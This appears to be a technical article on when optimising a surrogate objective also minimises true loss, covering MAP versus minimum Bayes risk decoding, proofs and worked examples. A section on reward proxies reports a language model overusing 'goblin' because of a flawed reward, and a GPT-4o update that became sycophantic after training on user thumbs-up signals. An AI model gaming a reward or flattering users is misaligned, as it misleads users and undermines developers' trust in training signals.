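# When optimising a surrogate objective also minimises the true task loss: sequence decoding and learned proxies

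## Surrogate objectives, true losses and two ways they can agree

A surrogate objective is a quantity that a system optimises in place of the true loss, or task loss, which is the measure people use to judge its output. The two differ in most systems that produce sequences, such as speech recognisers, machine translators and chatbots, often because the true loss is hard to compute or exists only as people's opinions. A speech recogniser typically returns the sentence with the highest probability, while its developers count the words it gets wrong. Chatbot developers train towards a numerical score, but their aim is to satisfy users. Whether optimising the surrogate works depends on how well its optimum scores on the true loss.

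Mangu, Brill and Stolcke give a small example of the problem in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*. A speaker said "I'm doing fine", and a recogniser produced ten candidate transcripts with a probability for each. The most probable, at 0.16, was "I do inside", which has every word wrong. "By doing fine" has one word wrong, but its probability was 0.11. Six of the ten candidates began with "by doing" and differed in their last word. Their combined probability was 0.45, but it was divided among them, so none of the six came first.

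The language-model case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and the frequent use continued in later models. OpenAI traced it to a reward, a score used in training, that was meant to encourage the playful style of an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions of these creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written with and without the Nerdy prompt.

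These failures differ because the Nerdy reward was a flawed estimate of something OpenAI wanted, whereas the recogniser's surrogate, sentence probability, was never an estimate of word errors. A proxy is a surrogate meant to estimate the true criterion, as the Nerdy reward was.

### Posterior, loss and risk

For a fixed input, such as a stretch of audio, p(v) is the probability that v is the correct output. This distribution over outputs is called the posterior. It is the true posterior if the probabilities are those of the data, and the model posterior if they are the system's own estimates. The definitions below work with either, though a real system has only the model posterior.

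A loss L(v, w) is the cost of returning w when v is correct. The system does not know v, so the best it can do is average over the possibilities. The result is the risk of w:

R(w) = Σᵥ p(v) L(v, w)

Two losses matter most for sequences. The 0-1 loss is 0 if the two sequences are identical and 1 otherwise, so one wrong word gives the same loss as twenty. The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Turning "I do inside" into "I'm doing fine" takes three substitutions. Turning "well I think so" into "I think so" takes one deletion, whereas comparing them position by position would mark every word as wrong. Word error rate, the standard score in speech recognition, is the edit distance in words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough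 extra words.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding returns the sequence with the highest p(w). Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the sequence with the lowest R(w) under a chosen loss. MAP turns out to be a special case of MBR, because under 0-1 loss

R(w) = Σ p(v) over all v ≠ w = 1 − p(w),

and whatever maximises p(w) minimises 1 − p(w).

MAP decoding is therefore the right rule when the loss counts wrong sentences. In *Error Measures and Bayes Decision Rules Revisited with Applications to POS Tagging*, Ney, Popović and Sündermann criticised language processing for using this rule almost everywhere while counting errors symbol by symbol. They derived the alternative for part-of-speech tagging, where the output has a fixed length and the loss is the number of wrong tags. The risk then splits into one term per position, and the best tag at each position is the one with the highest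 probability summed over all sequences with that tag in that position. The resulting sequence may itself be rather improbable.

The same arithmetic applies to the ten transcripts. All have three words, and no word appears in two different positions, so edit distance is the number of mismatched positions. The expected number of correct words is the sum of the three word probabilities. This is 0.34 + 0.29 + 0.16 = 0.79 for "I do inside" and 0.45 + 0.49 + 0.28 = 1.22 for "by doing fine". Rescaling the ten transcripts' probabilities to sum to one gives risks of 2.00 and 1.46 word errors. MBR decoding picks "by doing fine".

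The two rules can agree under edit distance, for instance whenever one sequence has more than half of the posterior probability. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012) derives simple conditions for such agreement.

### How systems approximate the two rules

Neither rule can be computed by brute force, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more twenty-token sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe.

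The usual approximation to MAP decoding is beam search, which builds outputs from left to right, starting from an empty sequence. At each step it extends every unfinished sequence it holds by every token in the vocabulary, adds the new token's log-probability to the running total, and keeps only the n sequences with the highest totals, where n is the beam size. It stops when the best of them ends in an end-of-sentence token. Beam search can miss the most probable sequence if that sequence's early tokens score too low for it to be kept.

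Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often beam search misses a translation model's most probable output. They compared it with an exact search, which uses the fact that each added token can only lower a sequence's probability and so abandons any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found. On 2,169 sentences translated from English to German, beam search missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time with a beam size of 10 and 53.6% with a beam size of 100. For German to English, *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) reports a rate of around 20% even with very large beams, so the rate depends on the model and the language pair. The misses improved Stahlberg and Byrne's translations, because the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of their sentences. Exact search cut the BLEU score (a measure of word overlap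 with a reference translation) from 30.3 to 2.1. Results for beam search therefore don't carry over exactly to MAP decoding, and they can make MAP decoding look much better than it is.

MBR decoding has to approximate both the set of candidates and the average over possible correct answers. In *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) used the recogniser's list of its N best hypotheses for both. They computed each hypothesis's expected word error against the whole list, weighted by probability, and returned the hypothesis with the lowest error. Recognition improved on two collections of spontaneous speech.

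More recent work draws random samples from the model instead. It also tends to use utility, a loss with its sign reversed, which scores how good one output is when another serves as the reference. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, score each candidate by its average utility against the samples. That average is an unbiased estimate of the expected utility under the model, which an average over a beam-search list is not. Comparing N samples with each other takes N² utility computations, but the number of candidates can differ from the number of references. Eikema and Aziz got better translations from 1,005 candidates and 100 references (100,500 computations) than from 405 of each (164,025). Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove that under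 certain assumptions the result approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of references, so halving the guaranteed gap takes about four times as many references.

The best comparison of beam search and MBR decoding for current speech systems is in Jinnai (2025), *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*. On clean recordings of read English, the recogniser Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.6% with a beam of 20, 3.1% with MBR decoding from four samples and 2.9% from 64. The utility was BLEU rather than word error rate, because choosing outputs by a metric inflates scores on that metric. MBR decoding was therefore also optimising a surrogate. On meeting recordings with added noise, it raised the word error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many of those utterances are only a word or two long ("yeah", "hmm"). Jinnai's likely explanation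 is that BLEU gives zero to any mismatch on such short strings and so does not distinguish between the candidates.

### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

A chatbot has no reference transcript to count errors against. Developers instead collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers they like better, and fit a reward model that assigns a number to any output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the language model is then trained by having it write responses to a prompt, rating them with reward signals, and making the higher-rated ones more likely. A reward signal doesn't have to come from a learned model. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o. It believes this helped to make the model sycophantic, so that it validated users' doubts and fuelled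 their anger. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

Best-of-n optimises the proxy without retraining the model. It draws n outputs from the model, scores each with the proxy and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n optimises the proxy harder, which makes best-of-n convenient for both experiments and proofs.

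KL divergence measures how far an optimised system has moved from where it started. If the original model produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the optimised one with probability π(y), the divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all outputs y.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when the new one favours outputs that used to be rare. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a known bound that Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses to compare methods of optimisation. With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.64 for n = 4 and about 3.2 for n = 64. However, the divergence measures only how far the distribution has moved, not whether the move increases or reduces the proxy's error. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of 0. The proxy wrongly gives the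 second a reward of 1, so it overstates the average reward by 0.33. Shifting the probabilities to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) gives a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the overstatement to 0.40. Shifting them instead to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) gives a divergence of 0.280 and lowers the overstatement to 0.15.

### Same optimum, or close in value

Optimising a surrogate might be safe for two separate reasons. The surrogate and the true loss may have the same optimum, however much their values differ. Or their values may be so close that the surrogate's optimum must have a true loss near the minimum, even if it is a different output from the true optimum.

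Let r(y) be the true score of output y and s(y) its score under the surrogate, where higher is better for both. (For losses, reverse the signs.) The first case requires only that the output with the highest s also has the highest r. Wahi gives the simplest instance, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which gives every output the wrong score but ranks them all correctly. Any strictly increasing function of r also works. MAP decoding minimises the probability of error, while MBR decoding under edit distance minimises the expected number of word errors, and they agree in this way when the same sequence happens to minimise both. A learned reward that ranks a worse output first fails this requirement, however accurate it is on average.

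The second case rests on a bound. Suppose the proxy is off by at most e on every output, so that |s(y) − r(y)| ≤ e for all y. Let y* be the truly best output and ŷ the one with the highest proxy score. The regret of ŷ is how much worse it is than the best by the true criterion, and it splits into three pieces:

r(y*) − r(ŷ) = [r(y*) − s(y*)] + [s(y*) − s(ŷ)] + [s(ŷ) − r(ŷ)]

The first and last brackets are proxy errors, so each is at most e. The middle one is zero or negative because ŷ has the highest proxy score. The regret is therefore at most 2e. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the proxy score is e too low for the best output and e too high for the chosen one.

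It follows that if the best output's true score exceeds every other output's by more than 2e, maximising the proxy must select it, so closeness in value guarantees the same optimum. If the search is imperfect and returns an output whose proxy score is d below the maximum, the middle bracket is at most d and the regret is at most 2e + d.

Here are both cases on three outputs.

| Output | True score | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
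|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Proxy P is off by as much as 2.20, so the bound allows a regret of 4.40, which is useless on a set where the worst possible regret is 0.60. But P picks A, so its actual regret is zero. Proxy Q is never off by more than 0.08, but it picks B, which gives a regret of 0.10 against a bound of 0.16. If its errors had all been below 0.05, Q would have picked A, because A leads B by 0.10.

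P also wrongly ranks C above B. This does no harm when a system can compare all three outputs, because P still ranks A first. But best-of-n compares only the outputs it has drawn, so if the sample contains B and C but not A, P will select C and lose 0.50. For best-of-n, the surrogate's ranking of the other outputs therefore matters as well as its choice of the best one.

The 2e bound requires the proxy to be accurate on every output, including strange ones that no one tested, and a strong optimiser is good at finding those. Limiting how far the system moves from the original model gives a weaker guarantee that can still be useful. Suppose the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M. Wahi shows that moving a KL divergence of D from the original model changes the average error by at most M√(D/2). If the move did not lower the average proxy score, the average true score cannot have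 dropped by more than that amount. With errors between −0.1 and 0.1, M is 0.2, and best-of-4 can lower the average true score by at most about 0.11. However, the drop can never exceed M anyway, and for best-of-n the KL bound stops improving on that limit as early as about n = 20.

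## When the most probable sequence also has the lowest expected loss

Under any metric loss, MAP and MBR decoding return the same sequence if one sequence has at least half of the posterior probability. Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions*, derived this rule for decisions in general and tested it on speech recognition. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney (2010), in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*, point out errors in the published text, and their group at RWTH Aachen University has issued a corrected version with the changes marked in red. The conditions proved below are the ones restated in the 2010 paper.

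A metric loss is never negative, is zero only when the two outputs are identical, and is symmetric, so L(v, w) = L(w, v). It also obeys the triangle inequality, L(v, m) ≤ L(v, w) + L(w, m). Edit distance meets all these requirements. It obeys the triangle inequality because editing v into w and then w into m is one way of turning v into m, and the shortest way cannot be longer.

### Proof of the one-half rule

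Let m be the MAP output and w any other sequence, including one to which the model gives no probability at all. The difference between their risks is

R(w) − R(m) = Σᵥ p(v) [L(v, w) − L(v, m)]

If m is correct, which has probability p(m), returning w instead of m adds a loss of L(m, w). If some other sequence v is correct, returning w may reduce the loss, but the triangle inequality limits the reduction to L(m, w). All these other sequences together have probability 1 − p(m), so

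R(w) − R(m) ≥ p(m) L(m, w) − (1 − p(m)) L(m, w) = (2p(m) − 1) L(m, w)

When p(m) is at least 1/2, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so no sequence has a lower risk than m. If p(m) is above 1/2, m is the only sequence with the lowest risk. If it is exactly 1/2, there can be ties, as when two sequences each have probability 1/2.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the advantage. If p(m) is 0.6 and w differs from m by three words, returning w instead of m adds at least 0.6 word errors on average.

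The proof doesn't assume that m is the most probable sequence, so it is useful with beam search, which often misses the most probable output. If beam search returns a sequence with a model probability above 0.5, no other sequence can be more probable, so this sequence is both the MAP output and the MBR output for every metric loss, and no exhaustive search is needed to confirm it. But a probability above 0.5 is hard to reach. A 16-word sentence whose words each have a conditional probability of 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.44.

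### A weaker condition for whole-number losses

Edit distance takes only whole-number values, so two different sequences are always at least 1 apart. This allows MAP and MBR decoding to agree in some cases where p(m) is below 1/2. Call a sequence a neighbour of m if its distance from m is exactly 1. Let S be the total probability of the neighbours and M the probability of the most likely one. Then m has the lowest risk if

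2p(m) + S − M ≥ 1

To prove this, we compare m with another sequence w at distance d and bound the contribution of each possible correct sequence v to R(w) − R(m). If v is m, the contribution is d·p(m). If v is a neighbour of m other than w, predicting m has loss 1 and predicting w has loss at least 1, so the contribution is at least zero. By the triangle inequality, any other v contributes at least −d·p(v).

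If w is not a neighbour, the remaining sequences have a total probability of 1 − p(m) − S, which gives

R(w) − R(m) ≥ d·p(m) − d(1 − p(m) − S) = d(2p(m) + S − 1)

This is not negative under the condition. If w is a neighbour, then d = 1 and w itself joins the sequences that can count against m:

R(w) − R(m) ≥ p(m) − (1 − p(m) − S + p(w)) = 2p(m) + S − p(w) − 1

Since p(w) is at most M, this is not negative either.

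For instance, suppose m has probability 0.40 and three neighbours have 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. Then S is 0.40, M is 0.15 and the sum is 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05. MAP decoding is optimal here wherever the other 0.20 of the probability lies, even if it is on sentences with nothing in common with m.

Without M, the condition could hold even when the MAP output does not have the lowest risk. Suppose a recogniser gives "turn left here" 0.40, "turn left there" 0.35 and "turns left there" 0.25. Only the second is a neighbour of the first, so 2p(m) + S is 1.15, and subtracting M gives 0.80. "Turn left there" has the lower risk, at 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 expected word errors against 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 for the MAP output. If the MAP output has only one neighbour, S equals M and the condition reduces to the one-half rule.

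A third condition under which MAP decoding is optimal is R(m) ≤ 1/2. The loss is at least 1 whenever the correct sequence is not m, so R(m) ≥ 1 − p(m), and a risk of 1/2 or less implies that p(m) is at least 1/2. The condition is therefore a special case of the one-half rule, and it misses some cases that the rule covers. If m has probability 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 is on a sentence ten words away, m is still the best output even though its risk is 4.0. The condition is mostly useful for interpretation. If the MAP output for an utterance has less than half a word error in expectation under the recogniser's probabilities, changing the decoding rule cannot lower that expectation. The threshold of 1/2 applies to the number of errors, not to the error rate. Dividing the loss by ten divides every risk by ten without changing which output is best, so the threshold would have to fall to 0.05.

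### How cheaply a system can test the conditions

Applying the one-half rule only requires comparing p(m) with one half. A language or translation model computes p(m) during decoding as a product of token probabilities. Length-normalised scores, which some beam searches use to avoid favouring short outputs, are not probabilities, so they can't be used in this comparison.

Checking the weaker condition takes one pass through the candidates to find the neighbours of m and add up their probabilities. Computing R(m) also takes one pass. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* gives the complexity of such tests as linear in the number of candidates, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a list of 10,000 hypotheses, the size that Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney used, a test requires about 10,000 edit distances, while comparing every pair of hypotheses requires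 about 50 million. A system can therefore run the test first and compute the full set of risks only for inputs that fail it. The proportion of inputs that pass varies a great deal between speech tasks.

A list can mislead, though, because recognisers usually rescale its probabilities to sum to one. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney also did this, and noted that rescaling assigns zero probability to every sequence outside the list. If m has a rescaled probability of 0.55 on a list that covers only 80% of the posterior, its actual posterior probability is 0.44, so the one-half rule does not apply.

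### When the best output has probability zero

*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System Combination* (Xu, Povey and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example in which the two rules disagree. A model assigns probability 0.4 to the sentence ABC, 0.3 to ADX and 0.3 to ADY, where each letter stands for a word.

| Returned sentence | Probability | Chance that the sentence is wrong | Expected word errors |
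|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| ADX | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| ADY | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| ADC | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

MAP decoding returns ABC, which has two word errors whenever it is wrong, while MBR decoding returns ADC, which always has exactly one. The model gives ADC zero probability, but ADC has the lowest expected number of word errors because it combines the most likely second word, D (probability 0.6), with the most likely third word, C (probability 0.4).

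The gap of 0.2 in expected loss between ABC and ADC is as large as the proof allows. Rearranging the inequality for the one-half rule shows that the advantage of w over m is at most (1 − 2p(m)) L(m, w), which here is 0.2 × 1. ADC reaches this limit because it is closer than ABC to both of the other sentences by the full distance between ABC and ADC. For ADX the limit is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, but its actual advantage over ABC is only 0.1. ADX falls short because it is two words away from ABC but saves only one error if ADY is correct.

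A decoder that picks from a list of the model's own hypotheses cannot return ADC, so its best choice is ADX or ADY, with a risk of 1.1. Searching all word sequences is much harder. Xu and colleagues attribute this to edit distance being non-local, because how a word in one sentence lines up with another sentence depends on the words around it. They expect the list needed to cover all plausible word confusions to grow exponentially with utterance length.

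Whether ADC is a better answer than ABC depends on how the transcript is used. Xu and colleagues point out that MBR decoding generally increases the number of wrong sentences, and that word error rate may be only a proxy for what matters. Someone searching a large archive of recordings may well prefer ADC because more of its words are right. A voice command that works only if every word is correct would succeed 40% of the time with ABC and never with ADC.

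### How much MAP decoding can lose

When no condition applies, the same inequality still bounds the cost of MAP decoding. Let w* be the output with the lowest risk and suppose p(m) < 1/2. The bound takes two steps, in a derivation made here and not taken from the literature. By the one-half inequality,

R(m) ≤ R(w*) + (1 − 2p(m)) L(m, w*)

The risk of w* includes the case in which m is correct, so R(w*) ≥ p(m) L(m, w*), or L(m, w*) ≤ R(w*)/p(m). Substituting this gives

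R(m) ≤ R(w*) · (1 − p(m))/p(m)

When p(m) = 0.4, the risk of MAP decoding is at most 1.5 times the minimum, and in the ABC example it is 1.2 times the minimum. The bound rises to 9 times the minimum when p(m) = 0.1, and at the tiny probabilities typical of long outputs it is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing.

MAP decoding can have much higher risk than the best choice when the most probable sentence, m, is isolated and the alternatives resemble one another. Suppose m has ten words and probability 0.2, and a second sentence, c, shares no words with it. Eight versions of c have probability 0.1 each, and each has a different word replaced by an error. If the loss is the number of mismatched positions, the risk of m is 0.8 × 10 = 8.0. The risk of c is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, although c itself has probability zero. The risk of MAP decoding is therefore 2.9 times that of choosing c,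 while the bound is 4. If the sentences have 100 words and everything else stays the same, the risks are 80 and 20.8, and the factor rises to 3.8.

Drawing a sequence at random from the posterior has a better guarantee. *On the Error Probability of Stochastic Decision and Stochastic Decoding* (Muramatsu and Miyake, 2017) gives the known result that, for symmetric losses that obey the triangle inequality, a random draw has on average at most twice the minimum risk. If w is the draw, v the correct output and w* the minimum-risk output, then L(v, w) ≤ L(v, w*) + L(w*, w). Averaged over v, the first term is R(w*). The draw w has the same distribution as v, so the second term also averages R(w*).

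The guarantee for MAP decoding is weaker than the one for a random draw whenever p(m) is below 1/3. A random draw can also have a lower average risk when p(m) is above 1/3. In the ABC example, its average risk is 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.14, slightly below MAP decoding's 1.2. In the ten-word example, it averages 4.3 against 8.0. Sampling is still not a good decoder, because the same lemma only guarantees a risk of at most twice the minimum, even when p(m) is close to 1 and MAP decoding is exactly optimal.

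Muramatsu and Miyake also show that if a system draws several outputs and returns the one with the lowest risk, the excess risk shrinks exponentially with the number of draws. The probability that w* is missing from t independent draws is (1 − p(w*))ᵗ, and when it is missing, the excess risk is at most the largest possible loss. The argument requires w* to have nonzero probability. In the ABC example, no number of draws will produce ADC, so this method cannot get below 1.1.

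### Losses that are not metrics

The one-half rule can fail for a loss that violates the triangle inequality, such as squared distance. Suppose the correct answer is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Returning 0, the most probable value, has a risk of 0.4 × 100 = 40, while returning 4 has a risk of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24. The triangle inequality fails here because the squared distance from 0 to 10 is 100, but the squared distances from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 10 add up to only 16 + 36 = 52. The posterior mean, which is 4 in this example, always minimises expected squared loss, a standard result that *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) also cites. With the plain distance |v − w|, which is a metric, returning 0 has a risk of 4.0 and returning 4 has a risk of 4.8, and the most probable value is the best choice.

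When there are only two possible values, predicting the more probable one, m, gives an expected squared loss of exactly 1/p(m) times the minimum. This factor is 1.67 at p(m) = 0.6 but only 1.01 at 0.99. The most probable value differs from the prediction that minimises expected loss whenever p(m) is below 1, but choosing it adds little loss when p(m) is high.

BLEU, the word-overlap score common in translation, does not give a metric either. To compute it, one finds the share of the candidate's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference. The corresponding loss is 1 − BLEU. Swapping candidate and reference changes the penalty and the number of runs in each share, so the loss is not symmetric. More importantly for the one-half rule,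 the loss violates the triangle inequality. Consider these three translations:

- "we will meet her at noon by the old stone bridge" (m)
- "we will meet him at noon by that old stone bridge" (v)
- "we will meet him at noon by the old stone bridge" (w)

The first two differ in their fourth and eighth words, so they have no run of four words in common. Their BLEU score is therefore 0 and the loss is 1. The third differs from each of the others in only one word. In both cases, the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, which gives a BLEU score of 0.70 and a loss of 0.30. The two losses through w add up to 0.60, which is less than the direct loss of 1.

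Now let m have probability 0.6 and v have 0.4. The expected BLEU score is 0.60 for m and 0.70 for w, so w scores higher even though it has probability zero and m has more than half of the posterior. Under edit distance, m still has the lower risk, at 0.8 against 1.0 for w. All three sentences have eleven words and their BLEU scores are the same in both directions, so m fails under BLEU only because the BLEU loss violates the triangle inequality.

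Smoothing, which avoids zero scores when no run of four words is shared, would make this example less extreme but would not make BLEU a metric in the mathematical sense. There is thus a reason to use MBR decoding in a system judged by BLEU, even when its model is fairly confident. Ehling, Zens and Ney (2007), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for BLEU*, built such a decoder and found that it improved translation quality when choosing from lists of the N best hypotheses.

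The F-measure has the same flaw. It is twice the number of labels shared by the returned and correct sets, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. If the correct set is {a} with probability 0.6 and {b} with probability 0.4, returning {a} gives an expected score of 0.60, but returning {a, b} always gives 2/3. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) proves that returning the most probable set, which minimises expected 0-1 loss, can have high regret under the F-measure. The Jaccard score instead divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels in the two sets, and one minus this score is a metric. Under the Jaccard score, {a, b} scores 0.50 and {a} is the best choice, as the one-half rule requires.

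An asymmetric loss can cause a failure even when the triangle inequality holds. Some evaluations average the word error rates of individual sentences, each of which is the edit distance divided by the length of the correct sentence. Suppose a recogniser gives "no not just yet" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. Returning the long version when "no" is correct makes three errors against one reference word, a rate of 300%. Returning "no" when the long version is correct makes three errors against four words, or 75%. The expected losses are 1.20 for the long version and 0.45 for "no", so the less probable sentence is better. The one-half rule still works here if each probability is first divided by the length of its sentence and the results are rescaled to sum to one, which gives "no" a share of 0.73. The usual corpus-level word error rate avoids this problem because it divides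 total errors by the total number of reference words, which is the same whatever the recogniser returns.

Even when the loss is not a metric, a high p(m) limits how far the best output can differ from m, provided that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is zero when the output is correct. The risk of m is then at most 1 − p(m), and the risk of any other output w is at least p(m) L(m, w). So w can have a lower risk than m only if L(m, w) is below (1 − p(m))/p(m). If p(m) = 0.9 and the loss is 1 − BLEU, for example, w must have a BLEU score above about 0.89 with m as the reference.

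### Choosing the best symbol at each position

The Hamming loss, which Ney and colleagues used for part-of-speech tags, counts the positions at which two sequences of the same length differ. It is a metric with whole-number values, so all three conditions apply to it. Its risk is

R(w) = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ(wᵢ))

Here pᵢ(a) is the total probability of all sequences with symbol a at position i, and MBR decoding picks the symbol with the highest pᵢ(a) at each position. If the positions are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of its pᵢ values. Choosing the largest factor at every position maximises this product, so MAP decoding returns the same sequence.

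Independence matters only for whether the most probable sequence also minimises expected Hamming loss. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) makes this point about classifiers that assign several yes-or-no labels to an item. Including every label with a probability above 1/2 minimises the Hamming loss even when the labels depend on one another, whereas minimising 0-1 loss requires their joint distribution.

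When labels are dependent, the most probable output and the one with the lowest expected Hamming loss can differ in every label. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) describes a case with three labels in which the best output is (1, 1, 1) for Hamming loss and (0, 0, 0) for 0-1 loss. This happens, for example, if (0, 0, 0) has probability 0.25, each of the three combinations with exactly two labels has 0.20, and (1, 1, 1) has the remaining 0.15. The most probable combination is then (0, 0, 0). But each label is present with probability 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.55, so predicting all three labels gives 1.35 expected errors, compared with 1.65 for predicting none.

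Choosing the best symbol at each position may even produce an impossible sequence. Bæk, Coll Macià and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced posterior analyses of hidden Markov models*, discuss this for models in which each hidden state depends on the one before, such as those that mark out genes in a genome. The most probable states at each position can together include a change of state that has probability zero under the model. The most probable path avoids impossible changes, but it tends to switch states too rarely and is less accurate per position. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* describes a similar problem in predicting how RNA folds. If the plausible structures fall into two incompatible clusters, the estimate can be a "chimeric" mixture with a high free energy, which makes it physically unlikely. One remedy is to choose a cluster first and then compute the estimate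 within it.

The disagreement may also be very small. Bæk and colleagues decoded the number of major earthquakes in each year from 1900 to 2006 with a two-state model taken from earlier work, and the two decoding methods differed only in 1918 and 1973. On counts of a fetal lamb's movements they agreed everywhere. Bæk and colleagues also study a compromise that returns the sequence s with the highest value of

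(1 − α) Σᵢ log pᵢ(sᵢ) + α log p(s)

Setting α to 0 gives the best state at each position, and setting it to 1 gives MAP decoding. Any value above 0 excludes impossible sequences, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In their simulations, a small α gave much more probable sequences with almost no loss of accuracy per position.

Speech hypotheses vary in length, so position-by-position voting needs an alignment first. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney align every hypothesis to one chosen sentence, the seed, and insert empty words where words are missing. Counting mismatches in this alignment can overstate the edit distance between two other sentences. With "a b c" as the seed, "a c b" and "a d c b" differ in four positions, even though inserting one "d" turns the first into the second. The count is exact when one of the two sentences is the seed, so picking the most probable word at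 each position never gives a sentence with a higher edit-distance risk than the seed. The new sentence can serve as the seed for another round. With ABC as the seed in the example by Xu and colleagues, the votes are 1.0 for A, 0.6 for D and 0.4 for C, so one round gives ADC.

The procedure may stop at a sentence that is not the overall best. But if 2p(m) + S − M is at least 1 and the MAP output m is the first seed, it returns m unchanged. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney state that in that case MAP decoding, exact MBR decoding, MBR decoding restricted to a list and the alignment method all give the same result. They left the complete proof for a later publication.

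### When many strings count as the same answer

For a mathematics problem, usually only the final answer matters, and a language model can reach it through many derivations. The loss between two derivations with the same answer is zero, so it is not strictly a metric on strings, though it can still be a metric on answers. In that case, the one-half rule applies to the total probability of each answer, summed over all strings that end in it.

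Suppose four derivations of the answer 12 have probability 0.15 each, one derivation of 15 has 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 is on other answers. The most probable string ends in 15, but the pooled probability of 12 is 0.60. Because this is more than half, 12 is the best answer under every metric on answers, including absolute difference. If the loss is 0 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the answer with the highest pooled probability is always the best, even if that probability is less than half.

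Majority voting over sampled answers approximates this rule. In self-consistency, a standard form of majority voting, the language model generates several explanations, each ending in an answer, and the system returns the most frequent answer. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that this is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 if two final answers match and 0 otherwise. Requiring the whole string to match would give MAP decoding. They use the connection to explain why the original work on self-consistency got its best results with the sampling settings closest to drawing directly from the model, and better results with samples than with beam search outputs. The vote estimates each answer's total probability across explanations, and only direct sampling gives each answer its correct share of the votes on average. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025)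 extends the interpretation to the "consensus" results reported for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reaches the same rule by estimating the answers' probabilities from the votes. If no answer is favoured in advance, the one with the most votes has the highest estimated probability. The chance of an unrepresentative vote falls exponentially with the number of samples. With two possible answers and a pooled probability of θ > 1/2 for the leading one, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that k votes favour the other by exp(−2k(θ − 1/2)²). For θ = 0.6, the bound is 0.14 with 100 samples and 0.0025 with 300. However, more samples only help identify the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong if the model's probabilities are wrong.

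Some systems weight each vote by the score of a reward model. According to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), this is also a form of MBR decoding, and it beats plain voting when the weighting moves more of the total probability onto correct answers. The one-half rule applies to the weighted probabilities once they are rescaled to sum to one.

Voting is the right rule only if a near miss is as bad as any other wrong answer. Suppose a model estimates a quantity with pooled probabilities of 0.4 for 10, 0.3 for 20 and 0.3 for 21, so a vote returns 10. If the loss is the distance from the correct value, 10 has a risk of 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 11 = 6.3, while 20 has a risk of 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3. The difference of 2.0 is again the largest possible under the one-half inequality, since (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2.0. With this loss, the system should return the median of the sampled answers instead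 of the most frequent one.

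## How often the two decoding rules agree in practice

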